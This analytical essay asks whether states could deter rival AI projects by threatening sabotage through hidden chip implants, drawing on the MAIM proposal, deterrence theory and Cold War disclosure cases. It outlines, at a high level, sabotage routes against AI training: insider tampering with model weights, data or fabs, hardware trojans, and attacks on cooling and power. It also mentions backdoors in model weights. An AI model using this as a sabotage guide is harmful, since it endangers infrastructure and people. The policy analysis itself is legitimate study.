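# Hidden Chip Implants as a Deterrent Against Rival AI Projects

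## Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage, and where hidden chip implants would fit

A hidden chip implant is a secret change to a computer chip, or to the board that carries it, that lets an outsider disrupt or control the machine. A March 2025 paper proposed that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. An implant in the chips a rival uses to train its AI could be used for such sabotage, but it is hard to use as a threat, because the rival must believe the threat to be deterred and the implant stops working once the rival knows about it.

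Suppose state A has secretly put a hidden switch into thousands of the chips in state B's largest data centre. A's analysts then conclude that B is about to start an AI project that A regards as a danger to its survival, and A wants B to call it off. If A keeps quiet, the switch gives B no reason to stop. If A tells B about the switch, B can take the chips out of service or stop using them for anything important. A might try something in between, such as a hint or a general boast about what its engineers can do. There is no public case of a state doing any of this with AI chips, so any judgement about whether such a threat would deter B has to draw on theory, models, experiments and past sabotage involving other machines.

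### What a deterrent threat needs

In the Netherlands Annual Review of Military Studies for 2020, edited by Osinga and Sweijs, the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman defines deterrence as A persuading B not to take a particular step by convincing B that the likely costs are higher than the expected gains. The chief lesson of a chapter in the same volume by Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is that whatever A does to raise the costs and risks matters only through its effect on B's perceptions. Mazarr also separates deterrence from compellence, which means forcing someone to do something. Demanding that B shut down an AI project already under way is closer to compellence, which strategists generally think is harder to achieve than deterrence.

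A state can deter a rival in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the rival's action likely to fail, as when a state puts enough troops on its border to stop an invasion. Deterrence by punishment leaves the action possible but threatens retaliation, as when a state says it will answer an invasion by bombing the invader's cities.

In both cases B has to believe that A can do what it threatens and would do it. Strategists call this credibility, and the Cold War shows how hard it is to establish. The United States promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Nobody doubted that the weapons existed, but once the Soviet Union could hit American cities in return, Freedman explains, it was no longer obvious that an American president would keep the promise.

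An implant reverses that problem, since B may readily believe that A would use one but doubt that A has one. Freedman says deterrence works best with clear red lines (acts that will bring a response), tied to vital interests and backed by credible messages and "known capabilities", which is awkward for anyone who hopes to deter with a secret device. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* draws a similar list from the economist Thomas Schelling. It includes the often overlooked condition of reassurance, which means B must believe that it will be left alone if it complies. An implant that stays in B's chips after B has backed down offers little reassurance.

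To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose B values the success of its project at 100, expects to spend 20 on it, and counts holding back as zero. Let p be B's estimate of the probability that A will successfully sabotage the project. With denial alone, going ahead is worth (1 − p) × 100 − 20 to B, so B holds back only if p is above 0.8. If A also inflicts a punishment worth −50 to B whenever it sabotages the project, going ahead is worth 80 − 150p, and B holds back once p passes about 0.53.

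The p in this sum is B's estimate, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the implant gives A a 90% chance of stopping the project, but B doesn't know about it, puts the chance at 30%, and expects no punishment. B then expects a gain of 50 and goes ahead. A will probably wreck the project, but deterrence will have failed. A may be content with that, since the project is dead either way, but it wanted deterrence so that it wouldn't have to attack a major power and risk retaliation if B discovered who did it.

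### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied this way of thinking to AI. Dan Hendrycks founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. When the paper appeared, Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems (McKay, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*). The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under this deterrence regime, any state that bids for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

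The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that builds such a system and keeps control of it may soon have weapons that no other state can match. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends a proposal Hendrycks co-wrote, suggests that these weapons might even undermine rivals' nuclear deterrents. If the state loses control of the system, everybody is in danger, including its allies. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, rivals therefore have grounds to threaten or carry out preventive sabotage in either case. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends would not reassure Russia.

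They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation engineers the next. They think this is the most likely way for one state to get too far ahead for others to catch up. They think it is also a likely way for that state to lose control, because people would be supervising very little of the work. They write that a huge fleet of AI systems doing such research would clearly warrant disruption.

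A threat of sabotage also requires that sabotage be feasible. The proposal relies on AI's physical needs, since a leading project requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are large, hot and hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues reject burying the data centres as prohibitively slow and expensive, and say a buried facility would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". They grant that a state could fix these weaknesses, but the time and money required would set it back in the race.

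The means of attack form an escalation ladder, a ranked series of responses that a state can climb as milder ones fail. Any attack meant to disable or set back a rival's AI project is a maiming attack, whatever its rung. In the order in which Hendrycks and colleagues give them, the rungs are:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies quietly find out what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
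2. Covert sabotage. Insiders, planted or blackmailed, tamper with training data, with model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or with the facilities that fabricate AI chips. Hackers degrade the training process so that the finished system turns out mediocre.
3. Overt cyberattack. Attackers go for a data centre's cooling or for nearby power plants, and no longer mind if the rival notices.
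4. Physical attack on data centres, which the authors think will probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime of this kind, called "Threat of Sabotage", in which escalation can go as far as destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

Rungs two to four deter mostly by denial, since they threaten B with the failure of its project. The fifth adds punishment. The proposal's advocates have not always been consistent about which of the two they mean. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presented the paper to a wide public, calls on the United States to make clear that a destabilising AI project "will provoke retaliation". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation,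 meaning that states disrupt a project when they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They add that B doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of sabotage alone can deter a state.

The later version is more careful and more favorable to implants. A device that ruins a training run is a means of denial, and it can work without anyone knowing who planted it. But to be deterred, B must still believe that its project is likely to fail before committing to it. Critics such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM*, doubt both that sabotage could credibly deny progress and that anyone could monitor the red lines.

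### Known readiness and unnoticed sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to explain the escalation ladder to one another. They write that for deterrence to hold, each side's "readiness to maim must be common knowledge". This means that B knows that A is ready, A knows that B knows, B knows that A knows that B knows, and so on. The purpose is partly to frighten B and partly to prevent accidents. If both sides understand that a cyberattack on a data centre is a middle rung of an escalation ladder over AI, B is less likely to mistake such an attack for the start of a general war.

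The second rung doesn't fit this easily. Training a large AI system is a long process with uncertain results, and Hendrycks and colleagues say this helps the saboteur by giving cover to an attack. They also see an advantage in attacks that leave few signs of intrusion, because these cause little diplomatic trouble. Both points are probably true, but if engineers blame a failed training run on bad luck, their government learns nothing about A's readiness to sabotage another. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to use mounting interventions to communicate their discomfort. They say states can use early escalations to show a rival that it has crossed a line when all other communication has failed; that only works if the rival notices the intervention.

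One possible solution is to separate A's general readiness to sabotage from any particular means of doing it. B may be quite sure that A's hackers are preparing attacks on its data centres without knowing about any specific attack. Hendrycks and Khoja assume this, describing preparation to disrupt a rival's technology as part of a cyber command's mandate. B can hold this general belief without A revealing any secrets. But B would believe much the same whether or not A had a switch in B's chips, and B may already have taken A's general readiness into account when it decided to go ahead.

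Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that ambiguity can strengthen a deterrent. Their example is the American hint that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might meet a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to find out. The example is weak support for an implant, because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and is unsure only about when it would use them, whereas B cannot see whether an implant exists at all.

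### Hardware in the MAIM paper

In the paper, which is the best-known statement of the idea, the covert rung includes using insiders to tamper with chip fabrication facilities, and a figure mentions making GPUs fail more often. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI accelerator, a chip specialised for training and running AI models. A large training run uses many thousands of them at once, so more frequent failures would interrupt and slow the project. The figure's wording doesn't require a change to the chip itself. An implant could in principle cause the failures, but so could bad software, heat or an unsteady power supply, and the cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues list include one on the software that deals with faulty GPUs.

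The paper also raises the possibility of off-switches that states would hold jointly. Unlike hidden implants, these would be declared off-switches, which are disabling functions that the chip's owner knows about. Two states that agree on one have no secret to protect.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want American chips to carry firmware (low-level software built into a device) that would make them harder to smuggle. For example, a chip could verify its own location. The TIME article similarly mentions building in limits on what high-end chips are authorised to do. The aim is to keep chips away from buyers who should not have them. A government could perhaps turn such a feature against a lawful foreign customer in a crisis, and foreign buyers have certainly thought of that, but the paper does not present the features as a way to deter a rival state.

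The paper's discussion of deterrence, chip security and chip supply does not propose that a state place implants in a rival's chips before a crisis. Its recommendation for improving the means of sabotage concerns cyberattacks, and a metric in its appendix counts zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. The closest it comes to a planted deterrent is in its discussion of information security, which mentions that developers could put backdoors, or hidden ways to control a system, in model weights and declare that they exist. This suggestion is relevant here because a thief may know that there is a backdoor without knowing how it works. But the backdoor would be in weights rather than chips, and the developer would be putting it in its own product.

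Using implants for MAIM is therefore an extension of the proposal and should not be attributed to it. The extension is still a natural one, because someone who accepts that states will tamper with fabrication plants and wreck training runs has no obvious reason to rule out tampering with the chips themselves.

### What separates an implant from a cyberattack

A hardware implant is a hidden change or addition to a chip or board that lets an outsider disrupt or control it. Engineers call an implant a hardware trojan if it is built into the chip's own circuitry during design or manufacture. *SALTY* (2025), a paper on detecting trojans, describes them as malicious changes to a design that usually have very little effect on the chip's area, power use or speed, and that ordinary testing rarely triggers.

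In a remote cyberattack, the attacker finds a weakness in software that B is already running, gets in through a network or with an insider's help, and does the damage. The attacker can begin after the crisis has started, if a usable weakness exists. Once B finds the weakness, it can often fix it with an update.

An implant has to be in place before B installs the chip, which may be years before anyone knows whether there will be a crisis. It is a form of pre-placed sabotage, in which a state puts a means of disruption inside a target's equipment in advance and may never use it. Dormant malware in a power grid is another form. A software update cannot remove a hardware trojan because it cannot rewrite circuitry. B may be able to work around a trojan it has found, but removing it means replacing the chip, which would be a serious problem for a data centre with a hundred thousand accelerators.

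This permanence is the implant's main attraction as a threat. B may fix a software weakness within days of A revealing it. If the implant is in scarce and expensive chips, B might know about it and still be unable to get rid of it for months. How much this helps A depends on what B can do in the meantime, and on whether A has to tell B which chips are affected.

An implant is permanent only as long as its chip stays in use, and operators replace AI accelerators every few years as better ones come out. A state that wanted a standing deterrent would have to put implants in each new generation, without knowing which one B would be using when the deterrent was needed.

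A third way to use hardware against a rival is to stop the supply. Hendrycks and Khoja note that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Because such a blockade is visible, it is a much simpler threat, but it does not affect the chips that B already has.

### Who could reach whose chips

No single firm makes an AI accelerator. The company whose name is on the chip designs it, usually with ready-made circuit blocks licensed from other firms. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, then fabricates the silicon. Other manufacturers make the memory chips. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and assemblers then mount the units on boards and build the boards into servers. *SALTY* names three parties that could insert a trojan: a vendor of licensed blocks, a rogue employee of the design company, and an untrustworthy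 foundry. Someone could also tamper with the boards or servers later. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines hardware supply-chain attacks broadly enough to include tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation.

American companies design the best-known accelerators. Nvidia, the leading seller, has no foundries and relies on Taiwan's TSMC to make its chips and do much of the packaging. The memory comes mostly from South Korea. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the dependence on Taiwan as an American weakness, and the TIME article calls it "a glaring vulnerability". China has its own designers, chiefly Huawei, and its own foundries, which lag behind TSMC.

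This suggests roughly which countries might be able to put implants in which rivals' chips. It is an inference from geography, not evidence of what any agency has done.

The United States is best placed to plant implants where a rival's data centres run on American-designed chips, whether bought openly or smuggled in. The design work happens under American jurisdiction, so the government could in theory compel, persuade or infiltrate the company that does it. Doing so would risk that company's entire foreign business. Chips that a Chinese firm designs and a Chinese foundry makes are much harder to tamper with. The remaining options are recruiting insiders and compromising what China still imports to make the chips, such as design software, manufacturing equipment or memory.

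China's position is nearly the reverse. It has no regular role in designing or fabricating the processors in American data centres, and it would need people inside an American design firm, a supplier of licensed blocks or a Taiwanese foundry to alter one. It has far more opportunity to tamper with the parts around the processor. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study of how spies or saboteurs might defeat an American project, has a section on hardware supply chains. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the study points out that many critical components of modern data centres come mostly or exclusively from China. IAPS also considers Chinese-made parts especially risky, but warns that parts from elsewhere may be open to tampering too. If China has planted anything, it is more likely to be in a power unit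 or a circuit board, and a threat to switch off the cooling may work as well as a threat to switch off the chips.

Russia has almost no place in the chip supply chain, so it would have to rely on hackers, agents and the higher steps of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja name it as the kind of state that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing chips, have excellent access to the supply chain but show little sign of wanting to use it against the United States.

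The "mutual" in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would not fully apply to implants, because each side's reach depends on what the other buys from abroad. Governments have been trying to buy less. American export controls, which are meant to slow China's AI projects, give Chinese firms a reason to build their own chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says the controls could have the unintended consequence of giving China its own supply chain, after which the United States could no longer put future mechanisms on the chips China uses. The paper discusses on-chip mechanisms in general, but its point also applies to secret ones.

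## Why a secret capability is hard to use as a threat

A state that got implants into a rival's chips would still have to decide what to tell the rival about them. Armed forces have faced the same decision with other secret weapons. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces it through Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks, and tells nobody. The machine works, but because it is secret, it doesn't deter a rogue American general from attacking. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) adds that the real Soviet Union built its own version, called Perimetr, and didn't disclose it for some time.

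The film's Soviet leaders could have announced their machine without making it any less deadly. Green and Long write about weapons that become less effective once they are announced.

### Concealing, claiming and demonstrating

A clandestine capability depends on a weakness in the enemy's own equipment or procedures, which the enemy can repair once it knows where to look. Almost any weapon benefits from some secrecy, but a new tank still works after the enemy has learned about it. Long says in the International Security podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that once a clandestine capability is revealed, its military value may fall to zero. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) describe a trade-off between the political advantage of showing the capability and the need to hide it to protect its usefulness in war.

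The example most like a chip implant is an alleged American effort to stop North Korean missiles before launch, using cyberattacks and electronic warfare. Suppose the United States can do this and wants North Korea to stop relying on its missiles. If it says nothing, North Korea will go on trusting them. *Conceal or Reveal?* describes rivals in this position as "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". If the United States says it can stop the missiles but offers no proof, North Korea may well think it is a trick, as an American general in the film does when he hears of the Doomsday Machine. If the United States makes a missile fail at a moment it has predicted, North Korea will believe the claim, but its engineers will look for the cause. If they find and fix it, the United States can no longer stop the missiles or credibly threaten to.

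In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, said, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." That is a sensible way to divide a large arsenal, but it doesn't help a state that wants to deter rivals with a capability it must keep secret.

### Why a bare claim carries little weight

"Rationalist Explanations for War", a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why it is difficult for a state to inform its rival simply by telling the truth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that Green and Long pay particular attention to the article. War harms both sides, so two states that agreed about how a war would end should both prefer a settlement along those lines to fighting. They may fail to reach one because each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't. Telling each other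 may not help, since a weak state that passes for a strong one gets a better settlement. Since weak and strong states both have a reason to claim strength, a rival learns very little from the claim.

In the invented case above, state B gives up its AI project only if it puts the chance of successful sabotage above 80%, and an implant would succeed 90% of the time. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 10% chance that state A has an implant, and A has no other means of sabotage. Suppose also that a state with an implant always says so, and that a state without one falsely claims to have one with probability q. If A says it has an implant, then by Bayes' rule B should put the chance that this is true at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q).

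If every state without an implant would bluff, q is 1 and B still thinks there is a 10% chance that the implant exists. If half of them would, the chance rises to about 18%. For B to put the chance of successful sabotage above 80%, it has to be about 89% sure that the implant exists. That requires q to be below 0.014, which means B must think that no more than about one in seventy states without an implant would lie about having one.

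Even this favors A, because it assumes that the owner of an implant always announces it. An owner has a reason to keep quiet, since the announcement may prompt a search that finds the implant, while a bluffer has nothing for B to find. If bluffers are more willing to talk than owners are, hearing the claim should make B think an implant *less* likely.

States do bluff about weapons. Mahnken describes how the Soviet air force staged flyovers at its 1955 Aviation Day parade to make a small fleet of Bison bombers look much larger. In the 1980s, the organisers of an American missile-defence experiment planned to blow up the target missile if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. The organisers dropped the plan before the fourth test, but they illuminated the target to make it easier for the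 interceptor to find, and this time it hit. Mahnken also suggests, in published advice that rivals can read, that the United States consider hinting at capabilities that may not exist in order to undermine its rivals' confidence.

Bluffing does carry a risk to a state's reputation. The Pentagon ended the missile-defence deception partly because its discovery would have damaged the belief in American technological superiority. A state with such a reputation has more to lose from a false claim, so B might give its claims more weight than those of a state nobody believes. But it is hard to see this making B 89% sure.

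A demonstration is much more persuasive than a claim, because a bluffer can't make a real missile fail or a real data centre stop. But demonstrating a clandestine capability also compromises its secrecy more than any other evidence would.

### When revealing is worth the risk

Green and Long suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a clandestine capability ask whether it could replace the capability if it lost it, and whether the adversary could counter it cheaply and quickly. A state can reveal a capability fairly safely if it has others like it and the adversary would need years to respond. It should keep one secret if it is irreplaceable and easy to counter. Long says the mixed cases are harder to judge, partly because someone has to estimate how long the repair would take.

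Green and Long's example of a capability to hide is an American programme called CANOPY WING. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed it in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command and control, including the control of strategic nuclear forces. It might have been enormously valuable in a war. But the weaknesses it exploited seemed fairly easy for the Soviet Union to fix, so the United States gave no hint of it, which Green and Long regard as an obvious choice. They think the Soviet Union may still have fixed the weaknesses in its strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s, and if the East German account is accurate, at least one Soviet ally had found out about the programme.

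The opposite case came in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner. The Reagan administration released intercepted communications of the Soviet air defences to show that Moscow was lying. This revealed that the Americans could listen to low-level voice traffic, a useful capability but hardly a unique one. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and Green and Long expected its powerful, rigid Air Defence Forces to resist a major overhaul. The case fits the tests well, but it offers little evidence about deterrence, because the administration wanted to embarrass Moscow and the intercepts were themselves the proof.

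Submarine tracking is the most useful case because American policy changed over time. Polmar and Moore write in *Cold War Submarines* that the arrival of the Soviet Yankee class of missile submarines had "a profound impact" on American antisubmarine strategy. During the 1960s the United States became very good at following Soviet missile submarines. Long says this gave the United States a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials kept the capability secret. According to Long, they expected the Soviet Union to fix this vulnerability easily if it understood it.

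A spy ring led by John Walker, an American navy man, gave the secret away. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* says the ring enabled the Soviet Union to decipher the US Navy's secure communications from 1967 to 1984. According to Long, the Soviet navy learned how exposed its submarines were and radically changed its programme. It built missiles with a much longer range so that the submarines could stay near home, protected by other Soviet forces. The United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

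Learning about a weakness did not necessarily allow the Soviet Union to fix it. In March 1978, more than a decade after the Soviets began reading American naval messages, the submarine USS *Batfish* intercepted a Soviet Yankee-class submarine in the Norwegian Sea and began to trail it. According to the Submarine Force Museum, Norwegian intelligence, American satellites and an array of underwater listening devices all helped to find it. Long says that by the 1980s American admirals were openly discussing their tracking abilities, including in congressional hearings. They had come to believe that the Soviet Union would find it very hard to build quiet submarines even if it knew a great deal about how the Americans found them. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

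This period supports the second test, but it also shows that the answer can be uncertain. Cote's history of Cold War antisubmarine warfare dates the arrival of truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s, so the advantage was shrinking in the same decade that the admirals were advertising it. Their statements may not have caused this, since Walker had been passing on secrets for years. But a state that reveals a capability because it expects a slow response may still misjudge how quickly its rival will respond.

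Mahnken's criteria for disclosure overlap with these tests. He also asks how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy would react, and how soon the state that reveals the capability could field something new. He says code-breaking and electronic warfare have been among the best-guarded secrets because an adversary can counter them quickly.

The value of revealing a secret capability also depends on timing. Long says that in a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it can reveal a capability to make the rival back down, but the rival may then repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Long therefore thinks revelation is most useful in long peacetime competition, where a state can lock in its gains, for instance by pushing the rival into a costly change of strategy.

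### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

A state can get round this trade-off, at least for a while, by showing its rival what a weapon does and hiding how it does it. Holmes, who teaches maritime strategy at the US Naval War College, gives the example of a navy that shows its anti-ship missile can hit ships at a certain distance but keeps the technical data secret. Submarine crews did something similar. Time's *Power Play on the Oceans* describes American hunters chasing Soviet submarines, in what the navy called "informal exercises", to give Soviet crews a healthy respect for American antisubmarine forces. A crew that cannot shake off its pursuers learns that they can find it, but not necessarily how they do it.

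Green and Long's main example is stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, which revealed most of what the KGB was doing to collect Western technology, and the United States allegedly used it to decide what false information to feed the Soviet Union. A chief architect of the deception at the CIA has claimed, citing unclassified sources, that the Pentagon put out misleading material about stealth aircraft, among other things. Green and Long think this material probably contained enough truth to persuade the Soviets that stealth was real, but too little to help them defeat it. In 1988 the CIA concluded that the Soviets had learned enough to anticipate the threat better, but it had no evidence that they had a system to counter it.

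It is hard to know how much the deception contributed to this. Mahnken reports that the American press had revealed stealth research by 1975 and that the defence secretary announced the technology in 1980, although the Pentagon didn't show the public its F-117 attack aircraft until 1988, five years after it entered service. American intelligence analysts estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defences would stay vulnerable for at least another decade because of poor sensors, weak information processing and slow development. The Soviet Union might have failed to counter stealth even with accurate information. Mahnken distinguishes such classified programmes from Green and Long's clandestine capabilities, which depend on a weakness that the enemy can repair.

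Disclosure can also help states other than the rival. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange about the journal article, discusses the danger that the technology will spread. Mahnken likewise says that states hide breakthroughs they don't want others to copy.

Secrecy also has military drawbacks. Holmes argues that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may perform badly or not at all. France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in great secrecy in the 1860s. Mahnken says that the army had little chance to work out how to use it, and that it made hardly any difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Green and Long say that the United States restricts its most sensitive programmes to small groups, and that the few people who know about all of them are senior and busy. As a result,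 officials planning deterrence policy may not know about the capability meant to support it.

### Applying the tests to a chip implant

None of these cases involves AI chips. Long mentions threats to physical supply chains among the growing opportunities for clandestine capabilities, but applying the two tests to an implant extends an argument about submarines and radio intercepts to a different kind of device.

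Whether A could replace an implant depends on what other means it has of sabotaging B's project. If A has several, it can more easily accept losing the implant, but B has probably allowed for some of them already, so news of an implant would add little. The implant would matter much more if B had closed off the other routes, for example by disconnecting its data centre from outside networks. However, Long observes that a means of crossing into isolated networks is likely to be more unique, and perhaps also easier for the adversary to fix, so A would have more to lose by revealing the implant in the case where revealing it would achieve more.

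A second implant would not be a reliable spare. If B found one implant, it would learn something about the supplier or agent responsible and could check everything else that came the same way. *Dual Use Deception*, an article on arms control, similarly argues that when a technology is deeply integrated into military and civilian systems, information that a state discloses about one system may expose others.

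The second test is harder to apply because B could respond by inspecting, isolating or replacing its chips, and these would take very different amounts of time. Inspecting the circuitry is specialised work, and finding no implants in a few chips doesn't show that the rest have none. Laboratory tests would be needed to find out how often inspection succeeds.

Isolating the chips could be much faster than searching them for an implant. If an implant waits for a signal from outside, B may be able to block the signal without knowing what it is. B could also save its progress more often during training, so that it would lose hours of work instead of weeks in a sudden failure, and move its most important work to chips from another source. These measures wouldn't stop every kind of implant, and some would slow the project, but B could begin them within days, without finding an implant first.

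Replacing suspect chips is the slow option, especially for a state that is short of chips. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says China has a large and growing deficit in computing power, which Chinese developers try to make up with smuggled chips, remote access to foreign hardware and domestic chips. Suppose a state has 100,000 suspect accelerators and can obtain 5,000 clean ones a month. Replacing them all would take 20 months. If the state learned that only one batch of 10,000 was affected, replacement would take two months. A therefore has a strong reason not to say which chips contain the implant, although a vague warning is also easier to dismiss as a bluff.

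If replacement is the only remedy, an implant resembles the noisy Soviet submarines, which took years to fix, but if isolation works, it is closer to a software flaw. A would have to guess which remedy B needed before making the threat, and it would know less than B about how B runs its data centre. A should also not expect B to be as slow as the Soviet Air Defence Forces. A company with billions of dollars invested in a training run has a strong reason to protect it quickly, though its engineers may resist a security service that wants to take scarce chips out of use.

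A might gain something if B's response were slow and expensive, even if B never gave up its project. Mahnken treats imposing such costs as a separate benefit of disclosure. But a good bluff could have the same effect, so this is a weak argument for planting a real implant.

A could try to prove that the implant exists without revealing how it works by announcing that some of B's chips will stop for a minute at a given time, and then stopping them. B would find this convincing. It might not know at first whether the cause was in the hardware or the software, which would give A some protection. But unlike Soviet engineers in the 1980s, who had no F-117 to take apart, B's engineers would have the chips. They could see which ones had stopped, compare them with those that hadn't, and examine some of them. Each further demonstration would give them more evidence. B might also regard even a one-minute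 stoppage as an attack.

A demonstration on A's own chips would avoid these problems, but it would only prove that A's engineers can make such a device. B would still not know whether its own data centre contained one. To use deception of the kind that may have protected stealth, A would need to know what B's investigators already believed and which channels they trusted. The United States knew an unusual amount about Soviet intelligence when it attempted this, and few states could count on knowing as much about a rival.

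Holmes's point about practice applies especially to implants. A can try out an implant on similar chips in a laboratory, but testing it on B's machines, running B's software, would risk discovery. A could therefore never properly check a figure like the 90% chance of success in the example above. A's leaders might hesitate to base a threat on such a figure, particularly if only a handful of them were allowed to know the implant existed.

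Long's warning about crises would also apply. If A revealed the implant when B was about to begin a dangerous project, B could pause, replace its chips and start again. A two-year delay may be worth little in a territorial dispute, but it might be worth a great deal to A in a race to build superintelligence if A used the time to catch up or negotiate an agreement. Otherwise, A would later face the same project running on chips without the implant.

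Mahnken recommends that states consider revealing capabilities that are losing their value anyway, which seems to fit implants better than his other suggestions. A could disclose an implant in a generation of chips that B was about to retire. This would prove that A had once had access and make B wonder whether its newer chips have implants too. A would lose little of immediate use, but it would show B which part of its supply chain to investigate. If the news got out, the chipmaker's other customers would start looking too.

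## The dispute over whether threatened sabotage can deter an AI project

A state that decided revealing its implants in any way would do more harm than good could keep them secret and rely on its rival's fear of sabotage in general. Critics and defenders of MAIM have argued since March 2025 about whether that fear would stop an AI project. They say very little about chip implants, but most of their arguments apply to them.

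### Fear without a visible weapon

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable. The victim can usually see it coming, knows who launched it, and will still have enough weapons for a devastating response, and both sides know this in advance. An AI project has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, the victim of sabotage may not know who did it, and nobody can be sure that the sabotage would work.

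Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong tests, because they judge a system of preemption by the standards of retaliation. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is meant to stop the programme rather than to answer an attack. They also argue that ambiguity can strengthen a deterrent, and Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, supports this with another example. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that its aircraft were safe.

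Here too only the threshold is vague, since Russia knows that NATO has fighters and missiles. Still, people can fear a device they can't see. Car thieves may be wary in a city where some cars carry hidden trackers, even if they can't tell which cars, because the police have caught other thieves that way. State B has no comparable public case to go on, and state A's unused implant in B's data centre doesn't provide one.

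A might deter a rival AI project, B, by using hidden chip implants to sabotage its training runs. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 30% chance that someone is sabotaging its runs, and assumes that sabotaged runs fail 80% of the time and other runs fail 20% of the time. After one failure, B should raise its estimate of the chance of sabotage to 63%, and after a second, to 87%. By then B may be very frightened without knowing what the saboteur used. However, A has had to attack twice, and B's engineers have two failed runs to study.

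Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a risk from an unknown saboteur can discourage a state from starting a project. But that risk is less useful for making demands, because B can't tell whose demands it has to meet or whether meeting them would end the sabotage. If A backs a demand with a threat, B will suspect A as soon as anything goes wrong, so A can't easily threaten B and stay anonymous.

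This matters because the saboteur also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they doubt that China would run that risk to stop an American AI project. Harris and Harris want American data centres secure enough that any attack on them could be traced to the attacker, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate. An untraceable implant would protect A from retaliation, which makes it more believable that A would use one. But A loses much of that protection once it announces what it will do.

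An unused secret implant therefore barely changes B's fear of sabotage. It gives A a better chance of stopping the project if that fear doesn't deter B. It could also make A's leaders more stubborn in negotiations, and B might notice their confidence, but a government with no implant can be stubborn too.

### Stopping a project or delaying it

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of the proposal, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. In terms of A and B, they are:

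1. B cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. A can monitor the red line.
3. A can communicate the red line clearly.
4. B believes that A is able to carry out its threat.
5. B believes that A is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost is greater than B's net gain from going ahead.
7. B takes costs and benefits sufficiently into account.

An implant could strengthen A's ability to sabotage B's project, if B believed in the implant, and could increase the damage. It would not make red lines easier to define or monitor.

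Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore the last good copy. He also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium-enrichment programme, which he says probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips may be of different makes and belong to different organisations, and he expects their operators to stop an attack before it reached most of them, if only by turning off the power. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects without halting them.

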